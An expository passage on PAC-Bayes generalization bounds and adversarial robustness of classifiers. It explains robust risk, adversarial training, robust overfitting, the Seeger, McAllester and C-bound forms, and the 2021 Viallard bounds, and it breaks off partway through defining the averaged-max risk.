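# PAC-Bayes generalization bounds for adversarial robustness

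## What is robust risk, and why does it differ between training data and new data?

A PAC-Bayes generalization bound for adversarial robustness is an upper limit, guaranteed with a stated probability, on how often a classifier errs on new inputs when an adversary may change each of them slightly. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to the use of probability distributions over models. Viallard, Vidot and colleagues published the first general bounds of this type in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021). They start from a weakness that Szegedy and colleagues pointed out in 2014, which is that a change too small for a person to notice can still change the model's answer. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

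In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) compared two copies of a network, one saved midway through training and one at the end. They tested both on a photograph of a car from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including automobile and truck. They attacked each copy by searching for small pixel changes that would cause an error. The middle copy still labelled the altered car correctly but the final copy did not, so further training had made the network easier to fool on this picture. Heat maps of the image regions behind each decision showed that the middle copy used the whole car, including the wheels, while the final copy relied only on the curved roof.

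### The perturbation set and robust risk

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its correct label, and $D$ the unknown probability distribution that produces such pairs. The ordinary risk of a classifier $h$ is the probability that it errs on a new pair:

$$R(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[h(x)\neq y\big].$$

To bring in the adversary, one has to fix which changes the adversary may make. These form the perturbation set. In most work it contains every change $\epsilon$ whose norm (its size, by some measure of length) is at most a fixed radius $b$:

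$$B = \{\epsilon : \|\epsilon\| \le b\}.$$

For CIFAR-10, the usual choice is the maximum norm with radius 8/255. The adversary can then change every colour value of every pixel at once, each by up to 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Norms are convenient but not necessary. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) lets the adversary choose from any non-empty set of alternatives to $x$.

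Robust risk is the probability that a new input has at least one allowed perturbation that the model misclassifies:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\exists\, \epsilon\in B : h(x+\epsilon)\neq y\big] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\epsilon\in B}\mathbf{1}\{h(x+\epsilon)\neq y\}\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so the maximum is 1 if any allowed perturbation causes an error. An input counts the same whether one perturbation causes an error or all of them do. Robust risk can never be lower than ordinary risk, because $B$ includes $\epsilon = 0$, which leaves the input unchanged. Suppose a classifier gets 10 of every 100 new images wrong without any perturbation, and another 35 wrong only under some allowed perturbation. Its ordinary risk is 10% and its robust risk is 45%.

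Nobody knows $D$, so nobody can compute either quantity directly. What one has is $m$ training examples, and the empirical robust risk over them:

$$\hat R_{\text{rob}}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{\epsilon\in B}\mathbf{1}\{h(x_i+\epsilon)\neq y_i\}.$$

The difference $R_{\text{rob}}(h)-\hat R_{\text{rob}}(h)$ is the robust generalization gap, and a generalization bound is an attempt to limit it without access to $D$.

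### Adversarial training and its inner maximum

The natural way to obtain a robust model is to pick the one with the lowest empirical robust risk. A rule that does this exactly is a robust empirical risk minimizer. For neural networks no practical rule does it exactly, and Montasser treats adversarial training, the standard defence, as a heuristic for it. Adversarial training looks for weights $w$ that solve

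$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{\epsilon\in B}\ell(w, x_i+\epsilon, y_i).$$

Training replaces the count of errors with a smooth loss $\ell$, usually cross-entropy, because the count has no useful gradient. For each batch of images, it searches for perturbations that raise the loss under the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

The search is normally projected gradient descent. Starting from a point near $x$, it repeats the step

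$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(w, x^t, y))\big),$$

which moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, after which the projection $\Pi$ pulls the result back inside the permitted radius. A common recipe is ten steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255.

Ten steps of this sort find a high point of the loss, but not necessarily the highest. A neural network's loss has many separate peaks as a function of the input, and a gradient leads only to a nearby one. Checking every possible change is infeasible, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can shift by any whole number from −8 to 8, there are up to $17^{3072}$ altered copies of one image. Formal verification can sometimes settle the matter by proof, but Viallard and colleagues note that such methods scale poorly or over-approximate what the adversary can do.

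The approximation can underestimate the true maximum but never exceed it. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Its experiments used one gradient step instead of ten to save computation. In one epoch (one pass through the training data), the share of validation images on which the network withstood a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5%. The network still withstood the one-step attack throughout, so the training loop showed no sign of the failure.

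### How large the gap is

In *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023) measured the gap for VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs to CIFAR-10, in 100 classes). The figures are test error minus training error, in percentage points.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
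|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ordinary error | 1.13 | 9.21 | 23.61 |
| Adversarial training, robust error | 9.67 | 51.41 | 78.82 |

The CIFAR-100 network's robust error is at least 78.82% on the test images and at most 21.18% on the training images, because the gap is 78.82 points and error rates lie between 0% and 100%. The rows differ in more than the adversary, since each comes from separately trained networks, and Xiao and colleagues do not give the attack or the radius beside the figures. The exact gaps are therefore hard to compare with those in other papers. Xiao and colleagues also cite a gap of the same order of magnitude, up to 50%, that Madry and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 in 2018.

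Robust risk differs between training data and new data partly because adversarial training adjusts the weights until the output is stable around each of the $m$ training images. A large network has enough parameters to do this more or less separately for each image, and nothing in the procedure forces the output to be stable around other images.

Newer training methods shrink the gap considerably. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo et al., 2026) reports a gap of 2.86 points. However, the same method reached a robust test accuracy of only 54.56% under a stronger set of attacks, so it misclassified about 45% of test images. A small gap makes training error a reliable guide to test error, but both can still be high.

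### Robust overfitting

During adversarial training, the gap between robust risk on training data and on new data tends to widen, and after a certain point it widens because robust risk on new data rises. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this effect in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020) and named it robust overfitting. Little of it occurs in ordinary training.

Robust test performance starts to worsen at a fairly regular point in training. In the run by Wei and colleagues, robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at epoch 108 of 200 and then declined, while robust error on the training images kept falling. Test accuracy declined markedly at a radius of 8/255 and slightly at 2/255. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, cut the learning rate (the size of each weight update) tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150.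 Robust test error dropped briefly after the first cut and then climbed.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) studies distillation, in which a student network learns to match a robust teacher network's probabilities instead of bare labels. Averaged over five distillation methods, one teacher's students lost 7.23 points of robust test accuracy between their peak and the end of training, and finished with a gap of 53.20 points. Another teacher's students lost 0.53 points and finished with a gap of 28.13. The first teacher was very confident about training images that the students could not learn to classify robustly, while the second was unsure about them. None of these students went through plain adversarial training, so the figures measure its overfitting only indirectly. But the paper also proves, for a simplified two-layer network, that a sufficiently confident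 teacher produces almost the same weight updates as bare labels, so 7.23 points is a reasonable stand-in for the loss under plain adversarial training.

The best-supported explanation for this gap concerns hard training examples. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images separately. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust training accuracy on the hard images began to rise and robust test accuracy began to fall, while accuracy on the easy images stayed level. Removing the hard images for the rest of the run improved robust test accuracy.

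Lee and Chung reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks, using six methods with ten random starts each, and found 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images that all of them got wrong at their most robust epochs. For a much larger architecture the number was 1,559, so the difficulty comes from the match between image and network rather than from faulty labels. They then built training sets in which such images replaced up to 20% of the learnable ones. The more they put in, the worse plain adversarial training did on test data. They interpret this to mean that a network that cannot find a robust pattern in an image fits the image's incidental noise instead, and that an adversary can exploit this noise in new images.

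Wei and colleagues give a different account, which fits the photograph of the car. Wheels help a network tell cars and trucks from the other eight classes, but they also raise the score for "truck" when the picture shows a car. Late in training, the network can reduce the remaining loss fastest by no longer using such shared features. The evidence is mostly correlational. Across several datasets and architectures, the most robust copy of a network used more shared features than the final copy. Xu and Zhang study the weights and find that, after the learning-rate cut, training moves them into regions where the loss curves more and more sharply. The largest curvatures grow about fourfold between epochs 100 and 150. These accounts are compatible, but only the work on hard examples tests its proposed cause by changing the training set.

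Researchers often avoid this problem by keeping the copy of the network that does best on held-out data, and some report results for both that copy and the final one, as in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). The problem remains for a bound that uses only training data, because empirical robust risk is lowest at the end of training, when robust risk on new data is rising. Another term in the bound must account for the gap.

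### Four kinds of statement about robustness

Results in this field take four logical forms, which are easy to confuse because each can be reported as a percentage labeled "robust".

A successful attack shows that, for one model and one input, some $\epsilon$ in $B$ exists with $h(x+\epsilon)\neq y$. Running the model once on the altered input confirms this. A failed attack doesn't prove that no such $\epsilon$ exists, since a better search might have found one. The share of test inputs on which attacks succeed is therefore an estimate of robust risk from below, as Xiao and colleagues stress, even when several strong attacks are combined.

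*This input is certified.* Again there is one model and one input, but the claim is now that no $\epsilon$ in $B$ changes the prediction. The certificate does not show whether the prediction is correct, and it applies only to this input.

An upper bound on a model's robust risk on unseen data covers all perturbations of each input and averages over all inputs that $D$ may produce. The bound may fail with probability at most $\delta$ over the random draw of the data used to compute it. It does not identify the inputs on which the model will fail, and it no longer applies if new inputs come from a different distribution. One way to obtain such a bound is to combine certificates with held-out data. Suppose a fixed model is correct, with a certificate, on 60% of 10,000 fresh images. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, adds a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/20000}$ to the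 remaining 40%. For $\delta = 0.05$ the margin is 1.2 points, so robust risk is at most 41.2% with probability at least 95%. Failed attacks cannot replace the certificates here, because attacks give only a lower bound on the error. PAC-Bayes bounds aim to provide the same kind of guarantee from the training data alone, without held-out data.

Some results state how many examples are enough to learn a class of models robustly. They apply to a learning rule and the whole class, and they cover every distribution that meets some condition. Montasser's theorem, for example, holds for any perturbation set and any class with VC dimension $d$, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It assumes that some model in the class has zero robust risk on $D$. Under that assumption, a majority vote of robust empirical risk minimizers, each fitted to a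 random resample of the data, has with probability $1-\delta$ a robust risk of at most a constant times $(d+\log(1/\delta))/m$. The theorem can't be used to calculate the robust risk of a particular trained network, because it leaves the constant unspecified and requires exact minimizers, while adversarial training produces approximate ones.

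## What is a PAC-Bayes bound, and what did Germain and colleagues prove?

A PAC-Bayes bound caps a classifier's error on new data at its error on the training data plus a complexity penalty. The penalty depends on how far training moves the model from a starting point chosen before anyone sees the data. To make this distance measurable, the theory replaces the single trained model with a probability distribution over models.

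### Prior, posterior and majority vote

Let $\mathcal H$ be a set of classifiers that label each input −1 or +1. The literature calls them voters. The prior $P$ is a distribution over $\mathcal H$ that has to be fixed before anyone looks at the $m$ training examples. The posterior $Q$ is a distribution that a training algorithm picks afterwards, usually one with more weight on the voters that did well. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$:

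$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}.$$

The KL divergence between the posterior $Q$ and the prior $P$ is zero when the two distributions are equal. If the prior spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 voters, a posterior with all its weight on one voter has a KL divergence of $\ln 1000\approx 6.9$, and a posterior spread evenly over ten voters has a KL divergence of $\ln 100\approx 4.6$. If $Q$ gives weight to voters that have none under $P$, the divergence is infinite.

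The terms "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics, where Bayes' rule determines the posterior from the prior and the data. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the posterior $Q$ can be any distribution, and the prior $P$ need not express a correct belief about which voters are good. The bound still holds with a poor prior, but it is loose.

One can turn $Q$ into a classifier in two ways. The Gibbs classifier $G_Q$ draws a fresh voter from $Q$ for every input and returns that voter's answer. Its error rate, the Gibbs risk, is the average risk of a single voter, $R(G_Q)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}R(h)$. The majority vote $H_Q$ involves no chance, since it returns the sign of the weighted average of all the answers:

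$$H_Q(x)=\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\,h(x)\big).$$

If voters with weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 answer +1, −1 and −1, their weighted average is −0.2 and the vote is −1. When −1 is correct, the vote is right, but the Gibbs classifier errs 40% of the time on this input. In practice people want the vote, but the theorems bound the Gibbs risk because an average over voters is much easier to analyse than the sign of an average. A further step then extends the result to the vote.

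### The general theorem and its proof

Viallard and colleagues trace PAC-Bayes theory to Shawe-Taylor and Williamson in 1997 and McAllester in 1998. McAllester's bound limits the difference between the Gibbs risk on new data and on the training data. Langford and Seeger in 2001, and Seeger in 2002, replaced this difference with another measure of distance and obtained a tighter result. In *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers* (2009), Germain, Lacasse and colleagues showed that these bounds and the others known at the time are special cases of one theorem with a short proof.

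Let $\hat R(h)$ be the share of the training examples that $h$ misclassifies and $\hat R(G_Q)$ its average over $Q$. Let $\Delta(q,p)$ be any convex function of two numbers between 0 and 1, which will serve as the distance between empirical and true risk. For a randomly drawn training set $S$, the theorem guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that every posterior $Q$ satisfies

$$\Delta\big(\hat R(G_Q),R(G_Q)\big)\le\frac1m\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\left(\frac1\delta\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\,e^{m\Delta(\hat R(h),R(h))}\right)\right].$$

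The inequality holds for all posteriors at once, so one can look at the data, try many posteriors and keep the one with the smallest bound without weakening the guarantee.

The proof begins with a change of measure, which replaces an average over $Q$ by an average over $P$ and charges the KL divergence for the exchange. For any function $\varphi$ of the voter,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\,\varphi(h)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\ln\left(\frac{P(h)}{Q(h)}e^{\varphi(h)}\right)\le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\,e^{\varphi(h)}.$$

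The equality holds because we multiply and divide by $Q(h)/P(h)$ inside a logarithm. The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, since the logarithm is concave and the average of a logarithm is therefore at most the logarithm of the average. Inside that average, the factor $P(h)/Q(h)$ changes the weights of $Q$ into those of $P$.

Let $\varphi(h)=m\Delta(\hat R(h),R(h))$, and write $X_S=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\,e^{\varphi(h)}$ for the average on the right, which depends on the random training set but not on $Q$. Since $X_S$ is non-negative, Markov's inequality implies that the probability of it exceeding $1/\delta$ times its mean is at most $\delta$. So, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\ln X_S\le\ln(\mathbb{E}_S X_S/\delta)$. This is the only step of the proof that can fail, and it does not involve $Q$, so a single failure probability $\delta$ covers all posteriors.

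Finally, we apply Jensen's inequality again, this time to the left-hand side. Since $\Delta$ is convex, the distance between two averages is at most the average distance, so $m\Delta(\hat R(G_Q),R(G_Q))\le\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\,\varphi(h)$. Chaining the inequalities and dividing by $m$ gives the theorem.

### The Seeger and McAllester forms

The theorem becomes usable once one picks a $\Delta$ for which the double average on the right is known or bounded. Seeger's choice is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities $q$ and $p$:

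$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The prior does not depend on $S$, so one may swap the two averages and average over training sets first, with the voter held fixed. This is where the proof needs a prior chosen in advance. For a fixed voter with risk $R$, the number $k$ of training errors follows a binomial distribution, so its probability is $\binom mk R^k(1-R)^{m-k}$. The exponential term equals

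$$e^{m\,\mathrm{kl}(k/m\|R)}=\left(\frac{k/m}{R}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-k/m}{1-R}\right)^{m-k}.$$

When one multiplies the two, every factor that contains $R$ cancels. What remains is the same for every voter and every data distribution:

$$\xi(m)=\sum_{k=0}^m\binom mk\left(\frac km\right)^k\left(1-\frac km\right)^{m-k}.$$

Earlier versions of the bound had $m+1$ in this place. In 2004 Maurer showed that $\xi(m)$ lies between $\sqrt m$ and $2\sqrt m$. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, used his result to state the form that most later work adopts: with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $Q$,

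$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(G_Q)\,\|\,R(G_Q)\big)\le K,\qquad K=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{m}.$$

They also extended the theorem from counts of errors to any loss between 0 and 1, and to voters that output any number from −1 to +1, whose size expresses confidence. For such voters, the Gibbs risk averages the linear loss $\tfrac12(1-y\,h(x))$, which equals the usual error count when the outputs are −1 or +1.

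The Seeger form does not isolate the true risk, so one has to solve for it. The bound is the largest $r$ with $\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(G_Q)\|r)\le K$, and a root-finding routine locates it easily, because the left side only grows as $r$ rises above the empirical risk. The McAllester form avoids the search. Pinsker's inequality, $2(q-p)^2\le\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)$, turns the Seeger form into

$$R(G_Q)\le\hat R(G_Q)+\sqrt{\frac{K}{2}}.$$

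Suppose there are $m=5{,}000$ training examples, the empirical Gibbs risk is 0.02, the KL divergence is 5 and $\delta=0.05$. A divergence of 5 corresponds to narrowing a uniform prior to about one voter in 148. Then $\ln(2\sqrt{5000}/0.05)\approx 7.95$ and $K\approx 12.95/5000\approx 0.00259$. The McAllester form adds $\sqrt{0.00259/2}\approx 0.036$ to the empirical risk and gives a bound of about 0.056. The Seeger form gives about 0.032, since $\mathrm{kl}(0.02\|0.0318)\approx 0.0026$. Both use the same data and confidence level, so the difference comes entirely from the looseness of Pinsker's inequality.

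The gap between the two bounds is largest when the training error is small. With no training errors, the Seeger bound is roughly $K$, here 0.0026, while the McAllester bound is $\sqrt{K/2}$, or 0.036. At higher error rates the two bounds are close. Germain and colleagues gave an example in 2015 with 1,000 training examples, an empirical Gibbs risk of 0.30 and again a divergence of 5. The Seeger form gives 0.373, and the McAllester form gives about 0.38.

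Another choice of $\Delta$, linear in the empirical risk, recovers a bound that Catoni published in 2007. The user must set its constant $C$ in advance, but the best posterior then has an explicit formula: $Q(h)$ is proportional to $P(h)\,e^{-Cm\hat R(h)}$, so each additional training error cuts a voter's weight by the same factor. In 2009 Germain and colleagues applied the theorem to linear classifiers, with a Gaussian prior around a weight vector $w_0$ and a Gaussian posterior of the same width around the learned vector $w$. The KL divergence is then $\tfrac12\|w-w_0\|^2$. With $w_0=0$, minimising Catoni's bound means balancing training errors against the squared length of $w$. A support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, makes almost the same trade-off, but its penalty for errors is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

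### From the Gibbs risk to the majority vote

Whenever the majority vote errs on an input, voters with at least half of the total weight err on it too. The Gibbs classifier then errs on that input with probability at least one half, and averaging over inputs gives

$$R(H_Q)\le 2R(G_Q).$$

Doubling a bound on the Gibbs risk therefore gives a bound on the risk of the majority vote. In the worked example, the McAllester form guarantees that the vote's error is at most 11.2%, and the Seeger form guarantees at most 6.4%.

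The factor of two can make the bound far too pessimistic. If 51% of the weight answers correctly on every input, the Gibbs risk is 0.49 and the bound is 0.98, although the vote never errs. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) attributes this weakness to the inequality depending only on the average voter. The inequality therefore does not account for whether the voters make different mistakes, which is the reason for having them vote.

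The C-bound, which Lacasse and colleagues introduced in 2006 and Germain and colleagues developed at length in 2015, takes the diversity into account. Let $R$ be the Gibbs risk and $d$ the expected disagreement, which is the probability that two voters drawn independently from $Q$ give different answers on a new input. If $R<\tfrac12$, then

$$R(H_Q)\le 1-\frac{(1-2R)^2}{1-2d}.$$

The derivation starts from the margin $M(x,y)=y\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}h(x)$, which is the weight of the correct voters minus that of the wrong ones. The vote errs when $M\le 0$. The margin has mean $1-2R$, and its square has mean $1-2d$. Markov's inequality uses only the mean of the margin and gives the factor of two again. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality also uses the variance, and it bounds the probability that $M\le 0$ by the variance divided by the mean of $M^2$, which is the C-bound.

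For a Gibbs risk of 0.3, the value depends heavily on how much the voters disagree:

| Gibbs risk | Expected disagreement | Twice the Gibbs risk | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The C-bound is tighter than twice the Gibbs risk exactly when the disagreement exceeds the Gibbs risk. Voters that rarely disagree mostly make the same errors, so doubling the Gibbs risk gives a better bound for them. If instead $N$ equally weighted voters err independently, the C-bound is at most $1/(N(1-2R)^2)$. For example, a majority vote of a thousand such voters, each wrong 40% of the time, errs on at most 2.5% of inputs.

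Experiments support the idea that disagreement matters. Germain and colleagues ran AdaBoost, an algorithm that builds votes by adding simple classifiers one at a time, on standard two-class data sets. Every five rounds, they measured the vote's error, Gibbs risk, disagreement and C-bound on test data. Neither the Gibbs risk nor the disagreement alone was clearly related to the vote's error, but the C-bound increased almost linearly with it. They also designed MinCq, an algorithm that finds the weights with the lowest C-bound by solving a quadratic program. It performed about as well as AdaBoost and the support vector machine.

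A guarantee is harder to get than a good indicator, because $R$ and $d$ in the formula are the unknown true values. It requires an upper limit on $R$, from the Seeger form, and a lower limit on $d$, from a similar theorem about pairs of voters in which the KL divergence counts twice. Suppose the training data show $R=0.3$ and $d=0.4$, with $m=5{,}000$, a divergence of 5, and $\delta=0.05$ as before, with $\delta$ split evenly between the two limits. Then $R$ may be as high as 0.335 and $d$ as low as 0.358, so the guaranteed C-bound is about 0.61, compared with 0.67 from doubling the Seeger bound. Estimation error removes most of the advantage in the top row of the table, 0.2 against 0.6, because dividing by the small number $1-2d$ magnifies any uncertainty in $R$ and $d$.

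Germain and colleagues address this by bounding both quantities jointly and, where possible, estimating $d$ from many unlabelled inputs, since checking whether two voters disagree requires no labels. *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021) trains the vote by directly minimising a PAC-Bayesian version of the C-bound. One can also draw $N$ voters and bound the probability that at least half of them err. More draws approximate the vote's risk better, but the complexity term grows in proportion to $N$.

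### Networks with random weights

In their 2015 paper, Germain and colleagues considered fixed voters and wrote that the corresponding theory for neural networks had yet to be developed. One difficulty is that a network's weights are real numbers, so a posterior concentrated on one exact setting of the weights has infinite KL divergence from any smooth prior. The usual solution is to make the posterior a Gaussian around the trained weights and draw new weights from it for each prediction. The guarantee then applies to this randomized predictor, called a Gibbs classifier, and not to the trained network itself.

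The size of the KL divergence depends on how precisely the weights have to be set. If the network still works when its weights move a good deal, the posterior can be broad and the divergence stays moderate. In 2001 Langford and Caruana used this for networks with two hidden units, by testing how far each weight could move before training error rose. The test fails for large networks, in which most single weights hardly affect the error.

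Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used gradient descent to find the broad region instead. They trained fully connected networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters on 55,000 MNIST images, with the ten digits merged into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. Bounds that depend only on network size are useless here because the best known upper limits on the VC dimension of these networks range from 26 million to 187 million, more than 400 times the number of images.

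Starting from the trained weights, they adjusted the centre of the Gaussian posterior and a separate variance for every weight to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. They used a smooth loss, as is usual in training, and the McAllester form, which is easier to differentiate. They centred the prior on the random weights from which training had started. Those weights are independent of the data, as the prior must be, and centring on them makes the KL divergence depend on how far training moved the weights rather than on their distance from zero. They picked the width of the prior from a fixed grid, which slightly loosened the bound through its $\delta$ term. Finally, they drew 150,000 weight settings to estimate the training error and computed the bound with the Seeger form.

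The error bounds for the six networks were between 0.161 and 0.223, each valid with probability 0.965. Their actual test error with random weights was between 0.032 and 0.035. For the network with the lowest bound, the KL divergence was 5,144, or about 0.094 per training image, whereas the total complexity term in the calculation above was 0.0026 per example. This larger KL divergence explains most of the gap between the bound and the actual error. The McAllester form would have given a bound of about 0.245 for the same network.

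As a control, they trained a network on random labels, which makes generalisation impossible. It fitted the training set almost perfectly but misclassified half of the test images. The KL divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound became vacuous. So although the bounds are five to seven times the test error, they can distinguish a network that has learned a rule from one of similar size that has memorised its data.

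### Training on the bound, and priors learned from data

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, made the bound itself the training objective. Since the Seeger form has no closed formula, they looked for one that loses less than McAllester's at small error rates. Their quadratic bound is

$$R(G_Q)\le\left(\sqrt{\hat R(G_Q)+\frac K2}+\sqrt{\frac K2}\right)^2,$$

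which is the tighter of the two whenever the true risk is below one quarter. With the numbers of the worked example it gives 0.033, close to the 0.032 of the Seeger form. Training also requires a loss between 0 and 1, and cross-entropy has no upper limit, so they put a floor under the probability that the network can assign to any class and rescaled the result.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they obtained competitive test error and non-vacuous risk certificates much tighter than earlier ones. The new formula explains only part of the improvement, because the certificates also improved when they trained with an objective essentially the same as Dziugaite and Roy's. They attributed this to their training strategy. On CIFAR-10, the new objectives gave no tighter certificates than the classic one, perhaps because the training loss remained too large for the quadratic bound to have an advantage.

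The choice of prior was a large part of that strategy. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained an ordinary network on one part of the data, centred the prior on its weights, and computed the certificate on the rest. The proof requires only that the prior be independent of the examples that enter the bound, so a prior learned from other examples is allowed. This helps because the KL divergence then reflects only what the network learned after the prior was set.

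Using some of the data to choose the prior leaves a smaller $m$ in the denominator, but the reduction in KL divergence usually makes up for it. Suppose Dziugaite and Roy had used half of their images for the prior and this had cut the KL divergence from 5,144 to 50. With the remaining 27,500 images and the same training error of 0.028, the Seeger form at $\delta=0.05$ would give a bound of about 0.04 instead of 0.16.

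Germain and colleagues had tried this on linear classifiers in 2009, taking the idea from Ambroladze and colleagues. They used half of the training set to produce seven candidate priors, replaced $\delta$ by $\delta/7$ so that the bound held for all seven, and learned the posterior on the other half. The resulting classifiers were competitive with AdaBoost and the support vector machine. Minimising the Seeger bound on all the data with an uninformed prior generally gave much worse classifiers, but an uninformed prior was also competitive when they minimised Catoni's bound and chose its constant $C$ by cross-validation.

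A learned prior can also turn the certificate into an ordinary held-out test. In the limiting case, all the learning happens on the first part of the data, so the posterior equals the prior, the KL divergence is zero, and the remaining examples serve only to measure error. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) argue in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* that this happened on CIFAR-10, where the posteriors of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had hardly moved from their priors and performed no better. If so, those certificates are valid but depend little on PAC-Bayes theory, and a plain train-test split would have achieved much the same with less effort.

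### Where the bounds stand in 2025 and 2026

García-Pérez and colleagues therefore worked without learned priors, which shows how strong the theory's guarantees can be using only the training data and a random starting point. They derived two closed-form bounds tighter than the quadratic bound, and a way to follow the gradient of the Seeger form directly even though it has no closed formula. On MNIST with all ten digits, the lowest error rate they certified for a fully connected network was 0.315.

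The random weights, as well as the bound, account for much of that figure. In a run with a slightly weaker certificate of 0.335, the network with random weights misclassified 16.3% of test digits, while an ensemble that combined many draws of the weights misclassified 9.3%. The penalty in the training objective had kept the posterior broad, which reduced accuracy.

On CIFAR-10 the best certificate was 0.738, for a small convolutional network with 9,946 parameters. Guessing among ten classes gives an error of 0.9, so the certificate shows that the network learned something. García-Pérez and colleagues call their CIFAR-10 bounds the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks, which is true only if bounds with learned priors are excluded. A network with 315,722 parameters received a slightly worse certificate, 0.758, and no network with nine or more layers, such as those in the earlier CIFAR-10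 experiments, received a certificate below 1. García-Pérez and colleagues blame the KL divergence, which grows with the number of weights even when the network effectively uses far fewer degrees of freedom. They think the theory in its present state is very unlikely to explain why deep learning works.

The problem is worse for large language models. According to *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), standard PAC-Bayes bounds on a model's weights are often vacuous for the amount of data available. The paper instead bounds the choice of a prompt, the text that instructs the model. There are far fewer prompts than weight settings, but with few examples a bound on prompts still requires an informative prior. As of November 2026, the best bounds for neural networks are still significantly weaker than estimates from a held-out test set, according to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking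 of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026). In Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 experiment, too, bounds from held-out images were tighter, at about 3% for networks whose PAC-Bayes bounds were 16% or more.

All of these bounds apply to unperturbed inputs drawn from $D$. A classifier with a certified risk of 3% could have a robust risk of 100%, because the theorem's loss is evaluated only once on each training example, without perturbation. In 2021, Viallard and colleagues extended the theorem to perturbed examples.

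## How does the 2021 PAC-Bayes bound for adversarial robustness work?

Viallard and colleagues presented their results at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, as the first general PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for adversarial robustness. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2018) had already used a PAC-Bayes argument, but only for particular neural networks and three gradient-based attacks. The 2021 bounds apply to a weighted majority vote over any set of voters, and to any norm and radius. They cover only problems with two classes, labelled −1 and +1.

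### Random perturbations instead of the worst one

Viallard and colleagues consider finding the worst perturbation intractable for a majority vote, because the sign function makes the vote's error non-convex. They therefore use random perturbations instead, an idea they take from Zantedeschi and colleagues (2017) and Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019).

For each labelled example $(x,y)$, let $\omega_{x,y}$ be a probability distribution over the perturbation set $B$, which can differ between examples. It could be uniform over $B$, or it could come from running an attack on $x$ and adding a little random noise to the result. The bounds hold for any attack in the sense that we can choose any such distribution, but each bound applies only to the distribution chosen.

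The averaged risk is the probability that the vote misclassifies a new input after a single random perturbation:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(H_Q)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D,\ \epsilon\sim\omega_{x,y}}\big[H_Q(x+\epsilon)\neq y\big].$$

This can be a very optimistic measure, since one random perturbation may easily miss the harmful ones. The averaged-max risk gives the adversary $n$ independent draws and counts an error if any of them succeeds:

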